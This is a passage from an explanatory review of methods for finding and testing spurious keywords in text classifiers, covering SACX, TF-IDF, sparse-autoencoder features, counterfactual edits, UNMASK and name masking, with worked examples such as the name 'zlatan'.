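Here *C* is the set of classes, *K*_*c* is the set of keywords for class *c*, and *K*_¬*c* is the set of keywords for all other classes. The backslash means "without", and vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If How-to had the keywords "how", "recipe" and "tips", and Opinion had "review", "blog" and "tips", two of the three keywords in each class would be unique, so distinctiveness would be 67%.

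Coverage is the average share of a class's keywords that occur in one of its texts:

Cov = (1/|*C*|) × Σ_*c* (1/|*T*_*c*|) × Σ_*t* |*K*_*c* ∩ *t*| / |*K*_*c*|,

where *T*_*c* is the set of texts *t* in class *c*, and *K*_*c* ∩ *t* is the set of keywords that occur in text *t*. Cross-coverage, XCov, uses the same formula but counts the class's keywords in texts that do not belong to it. Extrinsic distinctiveness combines the two:

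Dist_ext = (Cov − XCov) / Cov.

It is 0 when the keywords are as common outside the class as inside it, and 1 when they never occur outside it.

The researchers compared SACX with two baselines. The first, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives every word a weight, as logistic regression does, but with weights that separate the classes by the widest margin. They trained SVMs on the same 100 splits, took the 1,000 words with the largest positive weights for each class in each run, and used a selection-frequency cutoff of 60%. The second, TF-IDF, uses no classifier. It multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is smaller for words found in many documents, then averages the results over the class.

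The cross-coverage figures in the table follow from the other two columns.

| Method | Intrinsic distinctiveness | Coverage | Cross-coverage | Extrinsic distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.6% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 44.3% |
| SVM | 91.4% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 39.9% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 43.9% |

A text contains on average about ten of the 100 SACX keywords for its own class and between five and six of those for another class. The TF-IDF lists overlap heavily. "Love", for example, is among the top 15 words for four classes. SACX and the SVM perform similarly, although the researchers tuned three SACX settings on these measures.

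The SVM keywords were more stable, with an average selection frequency of 92% against 74% for SACX. The SACX average seems too low, because the top 15 SACX keywords in each class average about 92% and none of the others should be below 70%. The average may count the Spoken class, which had no SACX keywords, as zero. If so, the SACX average for the other seven classes would be about 85%.

These measures cannot detect a topic over-represented in the whole corpus. A footballer's name that occurs only in Narrative texts raises distinctiveness as much as a word characteristic of narratives in general. Rönnqvist and colleagues therefore treat the measures as evidence of usefulness and assess relevance separately.

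### The class without keywords

No word passed the cutoff for the Spoken class. The classifiers' average F1 score for this class was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 23.1 points across runs. Rönnqvist and colleagues suggest that the small number of texts, about 195 per validation set, may be the cause. But Lyrical had fewer texts, about 181, and an F1 score of 82.3%. Song lyrics and poems may be easier to recognise than spoken texts, which range from interviews to formal speeches.

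SACX gets no keywords for a class from a run in which the classifier recognises none of that class's texts. If this happens in 30 or more of the 100 runs, no word can have a selection frequency above 70%. The large standard deviation suggests that many runs failed in this way. The SVM list for the same class includes "applause", "interview", "you" and "think", so the texts contained signs of speech that XLM-R did not learn to use reliably.

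### Counting texts instead of occurrences

Corpus linguists have traditionally extracted keywords without training a classifier. They usually compare a target corpus, such as travel blogs, with a reference corpus of other texts. The standard method ignores the boundaries between texts and compares how many times each word occurs in the two corpora, so a name repeated many times in one long text can become a keyword because of burstiness.

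Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, proposed counting the texts that contain a word instead. Their measure, text dispersion keyness, uses the log-likelihood ratio

LLR = 2 × Σ *O* × ln(*O*/*E*),

where the sum runs over four counts: the texts with and without the word in each corpus. *O* is the actual count, and *E* is the count expected if the word were equally common in both corpora.

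Suppose the target and reference corpora each have 100 texts of 1,000 words. Three words each occur 60 times in the target corpus and never in the reference corpus, and they differ only in how many texts contain them.

| Word | Target texts with the word | LLR from occurrences | LLR from texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in two long discussions | 2 | 83.2 | 2.8 |
| Signature of one prolific author | 20 | 83.2 | 30.0 |
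| Word that many authors use | 50 | 83.2 | 86.3 |

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Counting texts removes the name from the two discussions but keeps the author's signature.

Egbert and Biber compared their measure with four others on travel blogs and concluded that it produced the best keywords. In *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, Gries (2021) welcomes the use of dispersion but objects that the measure discards too much information. For example, a word that occurs twice in each of the three longest texts gets the same count as one that occurs four times in one short text and once in each of two others. Gries recommends keeping frequency and dispersion as separate values. For finding document-specific words, ignoring repetition is mostly an advantage, but ignoring length can cause errors when the texts of one class are much longer than those of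 another.

### Stable words that describe topics

"Zlatan" was a SACX candidate for Narrative in 98% of runs, as often as "reuters" and more often than "how" was for How-to. It is the first name of the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović, who played for Paris Saint-Germain ("psg") from 2012 to 2016. Repeated training removes keywords that arise by chance from the split or the starting values, but it cannot remove an association that exists throughout the corpus, because every random split preserves it.

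Rönnqvist and colleagues regard these words as relevant, interpreting "bundesliga", "nba", "afp" and "reuters" as signs of sports and news, which are typical of the Narrative class. They consider it a strength that SACX finds specific proper nouns where these help to describe a class. Proper nouns make up 13.8% of the SACX keywords, compared with 6.3% for the SVM and 1.3% for TF-IDF. The SACX keywords also form tighter groups by meaning than the baselines' keywords, which the researchers take as a sign of coherence. But keywords that come from particular documents can also be coherent, as a list of footballers and their clubs would be.

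In *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification of register*, a study of the same corpus from a year earlier, Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021) interpreted such words differently. They trained SVMs on 100 random splits of about 25,000 CORE texts in 26 narrower classes and recorded the 50 features with the largest weights for each class in each run. For news, many of the features chosen in all 100 runs were grammatical, such as the past tense and verbs of reporting. "Uk" was chosen in 84 runs and "argentina" in 78, and the researchers attributed both to the topics of particular articles. Two of the researchers, Laippala and Kyröläinen, also helped develop SACX.

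In that SVM, the topic words were less stable than the grammatical features, so a strict cutoff would have removed them. In SACX, no cutoff can remove "zlatan" and keep "how", because "zlatan" is selected more often.

Laippala and colleagues also compared whole sets of features.

| Features | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Words and grammatical tags | 74.5% | 15.0 |
| Words only | 70.8% | 16.2 |
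| Grammatical tags only | 59.9% | 17.2 |

They interpret the combined model's smaller standard deviation as greater stability. But each standard deviation covers the scores of all 26 classes, which range from 50% or less to over 85%, so it also reflects how much the classes differ in difficulty. The model with only grammatical tags has the largest standard deviation of the three. The case for grammatical features as signs of news is stronger because the same features kept reappearing and have a clear connection to reporting events.

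The disagreement is partly about what keywords are for. According to Kyröläinen and Laippala's *Predictive keywords* (2023), Egbert and Biber think keywords should capture a corpus's "aboutness", its main topics and concepts. Kyröläinen and Laippala object that topics vary even within news, so a purely topical list may describe only the texts that happened to be collected. They recommend considering topical words together with other characteristics of the texts.

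Some topics belong to a genre. Recipes are about food, and the most stable words for travel blogs in Laippala and colleagues' study include "trip", "visit" and "locals". Sports reports are a class in CORE, with 2,444 texts in the part of the corpus they used, compared with almost 8,000 news articles. Sports vocabulary is therefore reasonable evidence that a text is a sports report. How well it predicts Narrative in new texts depends on how many of them are sports reports and how often sport comes up in other classes.

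For a developer who wants to classify new texts, "zlatan" is much harder to defend than "nba" because it depends on one player's career. "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" on the Opinion list are also suspicious, since they have no obvious connection to expressing an opinion and may come from the dates on blog posts.

The SVM that Rönnqvist and colleagues trained on the same splits had no sports terms among its top 15 words for Narrative. Those words include "said", "according", "added", "confirmed" and "announced", which suit reports on any subject. The difference may come from the classifiers or from the ranking. SACX ranks words by their average score, so a name that is decisive in a few texts can rank above a verb that helps a little in thousands. A high rank for "zlatan" therefore does not prove that the classifier depends heavily on the name for the class as a whole.

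### What a second corpus would show

According to Laippala and colleagues, the standard test of stability is to apply a classifier to another corpus with similar classes. Keywords can be tested the same way, by measuring how often each one occurs inside and outside its class in the new texts. If "said" is a class-level signal, it should still be more common in narratives than in other classes. "Zlatan" should become rare in texts from another decade, as should "bundesliga" in a collection with little German football.

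The overall measures would also change. If coverage fell from 10.1% to 7% in the second corpus while cross-coverage stayed at 5.6%, extrinsic distinctiveness would fall from about 44% to 20%, and the keywords would lose more than half of their ability to mark the class.

The second corpus should differ from the first in its sources, period and collection method, or both may over-represent the same topics. It also needs similar class definitions, since a keyword could fail simply because the new annotators defined Narrative differently. Kyröläinen and Laippala include coverage of new texts in their evaluation of keywords for news and blogs, but all their texts come from CORE, so their evaluation would not detect a topic that is over-represented throughout CORE.

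SACX could also be repeated on the second corpus, using a new classifier trained there. If that classifier also relies on football names, narratives may often be about football in both corpora. The names could still be unreliable in a third corpus, but there would be less reason to suspect that they are peculiar to CORE.

### Separating political terms from common words

Class-level keyword lists can mix words that interest a human reader with words like "also", whose use differs slightly between classes. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two kinds in speeches from the Swedish parliament. They trained BERT to distinguish speeches by the Social Democrats from speeches by the Moderates, the main centre-right party, after removing many references to parties and people. The model was 78.4% accurate on test speeches, while two human annotators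 correctly classified 58% and 56% of a sample of 100.

The researchers applied LIME to 2,000 other speeches, kept the ten most important words from each speech that was classified correctly, and assigned each word to the party it favoured. They dropped words that appeared in only one or two speeches and sorted the rest in two ways.

One way was to divide the sum of a word's LIME scores by its number of occurrences:

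*h*_*j* = (1/*m*_*j*) × Σ_*i* *W*_*ij*,

where *W*_*ij* is the score of word *j* in speech *i* and *m*_*j* is how often the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches. A common word with a total score of 5 and 5,000 occurrences gets 0.001, while a rarer one with a total of 2 and 20 occurrences gets 0.1. For the Moderates, the Swedish words for "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency" were near the top, and "as" and "one" were at the bottom.

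The other way represented each word as a list of numbers learned from general Swedish text, rather than using the LIME scores. The researchers found the direction in which these lists varied most, which ran roughly from political terms such as "budget bill" to general words such as "beautiful".

By contrast, common words dominated the first examples when they used Ribeiro and colleagues' method, which chooses texts that together cover many important words. The top-ranked speech had ten highlighted words, including "is", "the", "we" and "to". Only two had clear political content, "NATO membership" and "the coalition government".

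BERT classified speeches more accurately when the explanation consisted mainly of political terms. It was correct on 186 of 211 such speeches (88.2%), compared with 1,413 of the other 1,789 (79.0%). The difference of 9.2 points is almost four standard errors. Political terms may be better evidence, or speeches that contain many of them may be easier to classify.

Saynova and colleagues warn that patterns in common words may come from a few frequent speakers, and suggest that policy terms may be more robust. Splitting the data so that each politician's speeches stay together could test this.

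Sorting words by meaning is not enough to separate class-level signals from document-specific features. Common words can reflect a real habit of a genre, such as "you" in instructions, and a specific political term can depend on events. For instance, the Moderates can best use "left-wing government" as a criticism while the left governs, so the term's association with the party may weaken after an election.

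### Internal features instead of words

A classifier may respond to a broader pattern, such as sports results, that no single word represents. Recent class-level methods use a sparse autoencoder to look for such patterns in the activations. This small neural network rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, and is trained to make the combination match the original activations as closely as possible. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

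Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool called SAEfarer for this purpose. They applied it to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Each token has 768 activations in the layer they examined. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, at most eight of which can be active for any token.

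The tool ranks features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the articles that activate them. For example, a user can look for features whose articles the classifier often mislabels as Business instead of Science/Technology. Kerrigan and colleagues found features for sports scores, hostages, the Space Shuttle and two Nintendo game systems, along with some that were spurious or hard to interpret.

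Many of these features represent topics, which is appropriate because the classes are topics. In a genre classifier, a feature for hostages would raise the same question as "zlatan". A feature can also be less specific than its clearest examples suggest. For example, the Space Shuttle feature also activated, more weakly, on the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space.

The ranking uses percentages, so a feature that is active in three articles, all about sport, can rank above one that is active in hundreds, all but a few about sport. Rare features, like rare words, can therefore look like perfect predictors by chance. The tool displays how often each feature is active, which helps users notice this. Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that the rankings show correlations and cannot establish that a feature influences the prediction.

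*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this last problem by switching features off. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an autoencoder together with a small classifier that learns to reproduce the language model's labels from a limited group of features. A penalty discourages features that are active in more than about 10% of texts. The method assigns each feature to the class in which it is most active on average.

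They extracted 20 features from each of seven language models on each of four classification tasks. To measure a feature's influence, they set the feature to zero in the texts where it was active and counted how often the predicted label changed. The table shows averages over the four tasks for ClassifSAE, a standard autoencoder, and HI-Concept, an earlier method whose training directly rewards influence on the prediction.

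| Method | BERT: labels changed | Llama 8B: labels changed | BERT: texts that activate a feature | Llama 8B: texts that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 2.0% | 16.0% | 20.4% | 41.9% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 17.6% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 7.3% | 39.2% | 61.3% |

ClassifSAE's features were active in far fewer texts, which makes them easier to describe, but on BERT they had much less influence than HI-Concept's. With all three methods, changing one feature usually did not change the label, so most predictions did not depend on any single feature.

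Le Bail and colleagues measured a feature's interpretability by the average similarity of the sentences that activate it, using a separate language model to compare them. This measure favours features that track topics. Sentences about football resemble one another, while sentences that report speech can be about anything. A football feature could therefore score better than a feature for reported speech, even though reported speech is the better sign of news.

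### Retraining the autoencoder

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. The paper concludes that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

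In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) developed a measure much like selection frequency. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a general language model, took each feature from one autoencoder, and counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

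The unstable features mostly responded to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring (part of a word) for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activations in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided that part up differently. The features were therefore not simply noise, and an analyst who discards every feature that fails to reappear could miss information that is present each time in a different form.

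In these experiments, only the autoencoders were retrained, while GPT-2 stayed the same. SACX retrains the classifier and reshuffles its texts, so it tests for more sources of random variation. To match this, a study of internal features would have to train several classifiers as well as several autoencoders. A feature for football could still reappear every time if all the classifiers had learned from the same collection of sports reports.

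## Testing a suspected word by changing the text

"Zlatan" was among the most stable keywords for narrative texts, but it is a spurious feature only if it is associated with a label in the data, the classifier uses it, and that use is wrong.

A word can pass one of these tests and fail the next. For example, "never" is associated with contradictory sentence pairs, but a classifier may ignore that association. "God" is associated with the atheism newsgroup, and a classifier probably uses it, but using it is not a mistake because the group discusses religion.

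Counting is enough to find associations in the data, but to find out whether the classifier uses a word, researchers change a text and compare the predictions before and after. Ideally they make a counterfactual edit, which removes or replaces the suspected feature without changing the true label. An edit alone cannot show whether the classifier is wrong to use the word, because that depends on what the label means and how the texts were collected.

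### The smallest deletion that changes the label

LIME deletes words at random and estimates a score for each. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, search for particular deletions instead. They explain a document's class with a set of words that meets three conditions:

1. All the words occur in the document.
2. Deleting all of them changes the predicted class.
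3. Deleting only some of them does not.

Suppose a linear classifier assigns a post to atheism if its score is above 0. In one post, "keith" adds 0.7, "atheists" 0.6 and "livesey" 0.5, and the other words subtract 0.8, for a total of 1.0. Deleting any one of the three words leaves the score above 0, but deleting any two changes the class. Each of the three pairs is therefore an explanation, and one pair does not include "keith". A developer who deleted only "keith" and looked only at the class would wrongly conclude that the name had no influence, although the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

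The program finds such sets by first deleting each word alone. It takes the word whose deletion lowered the score most and tries deleting it together with each of the other words. It continues in this way, skipping combinations that contain an explanation it has already found. For a linear classifier, the first set it finds is as small as possible because the program removes the words that contribute most to the score first, but for other classifiers a smaller set may exist.

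Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, from a firm that helps advertisers avoid such content. The vocabulary contained 73,730 words, and a linear classifier was 96.2% accurate. With at most 30 words per explanation, the program could explain 84% of the classifications they examined. The smallest explanation for a page had 15.1 words on average. The program found about 25 explanations per page, which indicates that the pages contained much redundant evidence.

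Explanations averaged 9.2 words for pages the classifier wrongly flagged as adult and 15.3 words for correctly flagged pages. Deleting "searches" and "airline" from one wrongly flagged page changed its class. Another wrongly flagged page had a seven-word explanation that included "investments", "fund" and "domain". Of that page's 57 words, 44 also appeared in the most similar training page labelled adult. That training page was probably a list of links on many topics, so the error may have come from that page being mislabelled.

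"Welcome" also appeared in several explanations. Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, so the word may be a relevant feature even though it looks spurious. Deleting the word shows that the classifier uses it, but judging whether it is spurious requires knowing about such pages.

### Deleting or replacing a name

In a bag-of-words classifier, deleting a name has the same effect as replacing it with a word that never occurred in training. In a language model, the effect also depends on the rest of the sentence, so different edits can give different results.

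In a simplified example, a language model separates atheism posts from graphics posts, and one post reads "Keith wrote that each pixel needs three bytes". The model subtracts 1.4 for "pixel". It adds 0.8 for any personal name, because people in the atheism group often quote one another, and another 1.3 if the name is "Keith". It would also add 0.5 for a sentence without a subject, which is common in hurried replies in that group. The logistic formula converts the total into a probability.

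| Version of the sentence | Score | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|---|
| "Keith wrote that…" (original) | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| "wrote that…" (name deleted) | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| "Nadia wrote that…" (a name not in the training data) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| "Henry wrote that…" (a frequent graphics poster, whose name subtracts 1.3) | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| "Someone wrote that…" (neutral word) | −1.4 | 0.20 |

Only replacing "Keith" with an unfamiliar name isolates the word's effect, because it lowers the score by exactly 1.3. Using a neutral word instead also removes the effect of mentioning a person. Deleting "Keith" removes both effects too, but it damages the sentence, which raises the score again. Substituting Henry's name adds evidence for the other class, so it exaggerates the influence of "Keith".

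Developers can test reliance on one person's name by replacing it with several unfamiliar names and averaging the results. A neutral word is a better replacement for testing reliance on names in general. Developers can also use a placeholder such as "[NAME]", but the model may respond unpredictably if the placeholder wasn't in its training data.

### Similar sentences with a different word

Wang and Culotta avoided artificial sentences by searching the collection for real sentences to compare. For each sentence that contains a suspected word, their program takes up to five words on either side and looks for the most similar context in a sentence without the word. It measures similarity with BERT representations.

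They then compare the true labels of the two sentences, which are +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The estimated effect of word *w* is the average difference,

τ_*w* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*_*s* − *y*_*s**),

where the sum runs over the *N* sentences *s* that contain the word, and *s** is the match for *s*.

For example, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that". The first sentence is positive and the second is negative, so the difference is 2. It also matched a phrase about Spielberg's direction with one about the direction of someone named Kevin. Both are positive, so the difference is 0. If most matches for "spielberg" also have a difference of 0, the name is probably spurious.

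The formula doesn't include a classifier's predictions, so it estimates whether a word is evidence for the label, not whether a classifier uses it. Wang and Culotta selected for use in a separate step, by considering only words with large weights in a logistic regression.

Many words have no close match, and a poor match makes the estimate unreliable. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to classify each word as spurious or genuine. Its inputs include the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's weight in the original classifier. Its training data were words that human annotators had labelled.

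A higher AUC in the table means that this second classifier is better at ranking spurious words above genuine ones. The last column gives results for a classifier trained on words from the other collection for the same task.

| Collection | Sentences or tweets | Spurious and genuine words | AUC, same collection | AUC, trained on other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 90 and 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
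| Kindle reviews | 20,232 | 119 and 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 15,216 | 40 and 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 6,774 | 72 and 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are good enough to decide which words a person should check first, but not to replace the check. At an AUC of 0.776, the classifier misorders more than one in five pairs of a spurious and a genuine word. But it transfers fairly well, so developers may not have to label new words for every collection.

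The researchers also removed words from the film-review classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. Its AUC rose by up to 20 points on sentences where spurious words pointed to the wrong class and fell by about 20 points where they pointed to the right one. Overall performance declined because the latter sentences were more common, as expected when the test data share the spurious associations.

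Rare words caused many of the errors because they occurred too seldom to have good matches. A surname that appears in three reviews would have the same problem. The second classifier for film reviews also gave more weight to the similarity of the matches (1.3) than to the estimated effect (0.8). Its output therefore depends partly on how ordinary a word's contexts are, which is only indirect evidence about the word's meaning.

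### Comparison with a second collection

A word that matters in only one collection is also suspicious. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to find spurious words without human labels.

1. They score each word by BERT's attention, the weights with which the model combines tokens into a representation of the whole text. They take the logarithm of the score and subtract λ / log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty.
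2. They apply the same classifier to a second collection, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words with a much higher score in the first collection are candidates.
3. They replace each candidate with synonyms. If accuracy changes little, they treat the word as genuine and remove it from the list.

The third step is necessary because genuine words can also be specific to one subject. "Delicious" is important in restaurant reviews and almost useless in film reviews, just as "Spielberg" is important only in film reviews. If a classifier's prediction depends on the meaning of "delicious", replacing the word with "tasty" should not change the prediction.

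Annotators then judged whether the candidates really determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that the annotators confirmed as spurious.

| Collection | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, almost all of the improvement came from the synonyms. The confirmed words for kitchen products included brand names such as "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "Breville". Masking the confirmed words in training changed accuracy on other collections by −0.2 to +1.4 points, so these words accounted for little of the drop in accuracy between collections.

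The synonym test works less well for names. A surname has no synonym, and another saucepan brand may be just as strongly associated with praise. Replacement can also damage a sentence. In one example, the researchers replaced "bread" with "loaf", producing "keep loaf I made fresh", and the prediction changed from negative to positive. The classifier may have relied on "bread", or the odd wording may have caused the change.

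Ravuru and Srivastava object that the method requires a collection without the bias, and that such a collection rarely exists when researchers produce several collections by the same procedure. For names, whether this objection applies depends on which collections are compared. Restaurant reviews seldom mention Spielberg, so comparing film reviews with them should expose his name as a spurious feature. A second set of film reviews from the same years would probably praise the same films and so fail to expose it.

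*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) suggests examining the model instead of changing the text. It compares each word's nearest neighbours in the model before and after training, since training can move a spurious word close to genuine ones.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

The candidates in all these methods are single words. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to find other patterns too, such as a text's length or a word that two sentences share. They tried it first on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

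The program shows GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five patterns that recur in the examples but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code. The 125 batches produced 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the program discarded faulty code and duplicates.

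The program then uses 70% of the examples to test whether each pattern is significantly associated with a label, and repeats the test on the other 30%. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To pass, a pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. The program ranks the patterns that pass and keeps ten.

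The filter shows only that a pattern is associated with a label. To screen for patterns the classifier may rely on, the program takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.

Finally, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the label. The program runs the code again to confirm that the pattern has gone, and the second language model determines the label of the new text without knowing what it should be. The effect of one edit is

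Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT (points) | Pairs compared | Used by |
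|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | both |
| Second sentence contains a negation | contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | both |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | both |
| "All" or "never" in one sentence, its opposite in the other | contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | neither |

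The last pattern has the strongest association with a label, yet its effect was not significant for either model. The other model may not use the pattern, but the test does not settle whether BERT does. BERT's average fall was nearly as large as for negation, and there were only 27 pairs to compare. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have made the result significant.

On comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns. Six patterns contained names of ethnic, religious or other groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that annotators marked in the collection. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, so the language model's proposals included group names that simple counting missed.

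The largest fall, 67 points for BERT, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". The edits confirmed that BERT uses these words, but they don't show that the words are spurious, because insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic.

### Why no sentiment pattern passed

On two collections of film reviews, BERT passed none of the thirteen tests that had enough examples. Removing a pattern changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points in one collection and 0.7 in the other. The patterns were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "worst". Ravuru and Srivastava regard the result as correct because these words express what the classifier should recognise.

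But a classifier that recognises sentiment ought to use such words. The effects were probably tiny because the edits had to preserve the label. A favourable review without "excellent" must still be favourable, so it contains other praise that BERT can rely on. The result suggests that BERT can classify these reviews without the listed words, not that it does not use them when they are present.

The experiment also does not show that sentiment classifiers avoid relying on names. None of the patterns concerned a director or an actor, so it did not test words like "spielberg".

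### Names that occur in few documents

UNMASK requires a pattern to occur in at least five examples. A fairly rare name could meet that minimum, but the other steps require much more.

If a name occurs in *k* examples, the probability that all of them fall in a given one of two equally common classes by chance is about (1/2)^*k*. In the MNLI run, the largest *p*-value that passed the first statistical test was 0.00399. At that cutoff, a name that occurs in only one class must occur in at least eight examples in the larger part of the data, since (1/2)^8 is 0.0039. It must also occur in at least five examples in the smaller part to be significant at the 5% level. Because the smaller part holds 30% of the data, a name would typically have to occur in about 17 of the 5,000 examples to reach five there.

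GPT-4o also has to detect the name. It is instructed to look for patterns that appear in at least a few of the 40 examples in a batch. If 17 examples with the name are spread at random over 125 batches, the chance that at least one batch contains three of them is about 4%. The expected number of groups of three in the same batch reaches one when the name occurs in about 48 examples, or 1% of the sample.

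In a large collection, a random sample may also contain too few examples of a suspected word to test it. The toxic comments dataset has about 269,000 training examples. If 25 of them contained one person's name, a random sample of 5,000 would include, on average, fewer than 0.5 examples with that name.

The screening for use needs examples that contain the name but have a different label. A name found in only one class has no such examples, so it could fail the screening even if it passed these steps. Pretrained models are also likely to need the most checking on these names. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models resist spurious patterns by learning from the minority of examples that contradict them, but still fail when there are too few such examples.

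UNMASK did find one set of names, the Harry Potter school houses, in part of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Answers containing these names were preferred more often, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the topics of particular examples. They had no classifier to test in this experiment, so the result shows that the method can find names that are common enough, but not that a model uses them.

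A developer who already suspects a name can skip the discovery steps. They can replace other names with "Keith" in several hundred graphics posts and compare the predictions with those for the same posts with unfamiliar names. The number of test cases does not depend on how often the name occurred in training. It is difficult to know which of thousands of rare names to try, but lists from attribution methods or author records can help.

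### Side effects of an edit

An edit is informative only if it actually removes the pattern. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's examples, the second sentence denies that temples in Nepal can have a certain form because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o rewrote it to say that the temples "cannot" have the form because the style is "unknown". The program accepted the edit as free of negation because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The text still contains a negation, so a test using this edit would underestimate how much a classifier relies on negation in general.

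Other edits remove too much. The same rewrite eliminated four patterns at once, as UNMASK normally does when several occur together. The fall in probability is then the combined effect of removing the whole group, and the researchers describe it as an upper limit for each pattern. For toxic comments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. Interjections failed, although removing them along with other patterns had lowered the probability by 24 points.

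Removing one word at a time can understate a classifier's reliance on words that indicate the same topic. If an article mentions "zlatan", "psg" and "bundesliga", the classifier may make the same prediction when any one of them is removed. Developers can delete the words separately and then together. If only the joint deletion changes the prediction, the classifier relies on the group, and removing a single word from the training data will probably not help.

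An edit can also change the true label. One reviewer checked 100 of the edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of 50 on MNLI. In the doubtful cases, the edit had weakened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", which should make a good classifier less certain of a contradiction. If a tenth of the edits rightly lowered the probability by 40 points each, the average would fall by 4 points, enough to exceed the 3-point minimum without any reliance on a spurious pattern. Such errors can't explain the 15-point fall for shared words, because at that rate each would have to lower the probability by 150 points.

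Names are safer to edit than most words, since changing a name rarely changes the true label. Topic words are harder to edit, because replacing all the football terms in a match report produces either nonsense or an article about something else. To test whether a classifier relies on a whole topic, developers need real texts of the same class on other subjects.

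## Reducing a classifier's reliance on names and topics

If a classifier wrongly relies on a name or topic, developers can change its input texts, its training collection or its training method. These changes can raise accuracy on new sources and topics but lower it on texts like those in the collection, where the name or topic does predict the label. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on both kinds of text. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the classifier trained on cleaned posts was 11.7 points more accurate on web pages and 5.4 points less accurate on newsgroup posts.

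### Removing metadata and names

Headers, signatures and bylines follow fixed patterns, so a short program can strip most of them. Finding names in the body of a text requires a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks people, places and organisations. Developers can then mask each name by replacing it with a placeholder. Unlike deletion, masking preserves the number of names, which was a signal of the class as a whole in Petrenz and Webber's news reports.

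Much of the evidence on masking comes from authorship research, in which a program has to recognise a writer whatever the subject. Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated 2026) describes an experiment in which Sundararajan and Woodard tested a model that predicts text character by character on *Guardian* articles. Masking only the proper nouns raised the model's accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3% on new topics and from 69.8% to 82.6% on new genres.

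### Masking content words

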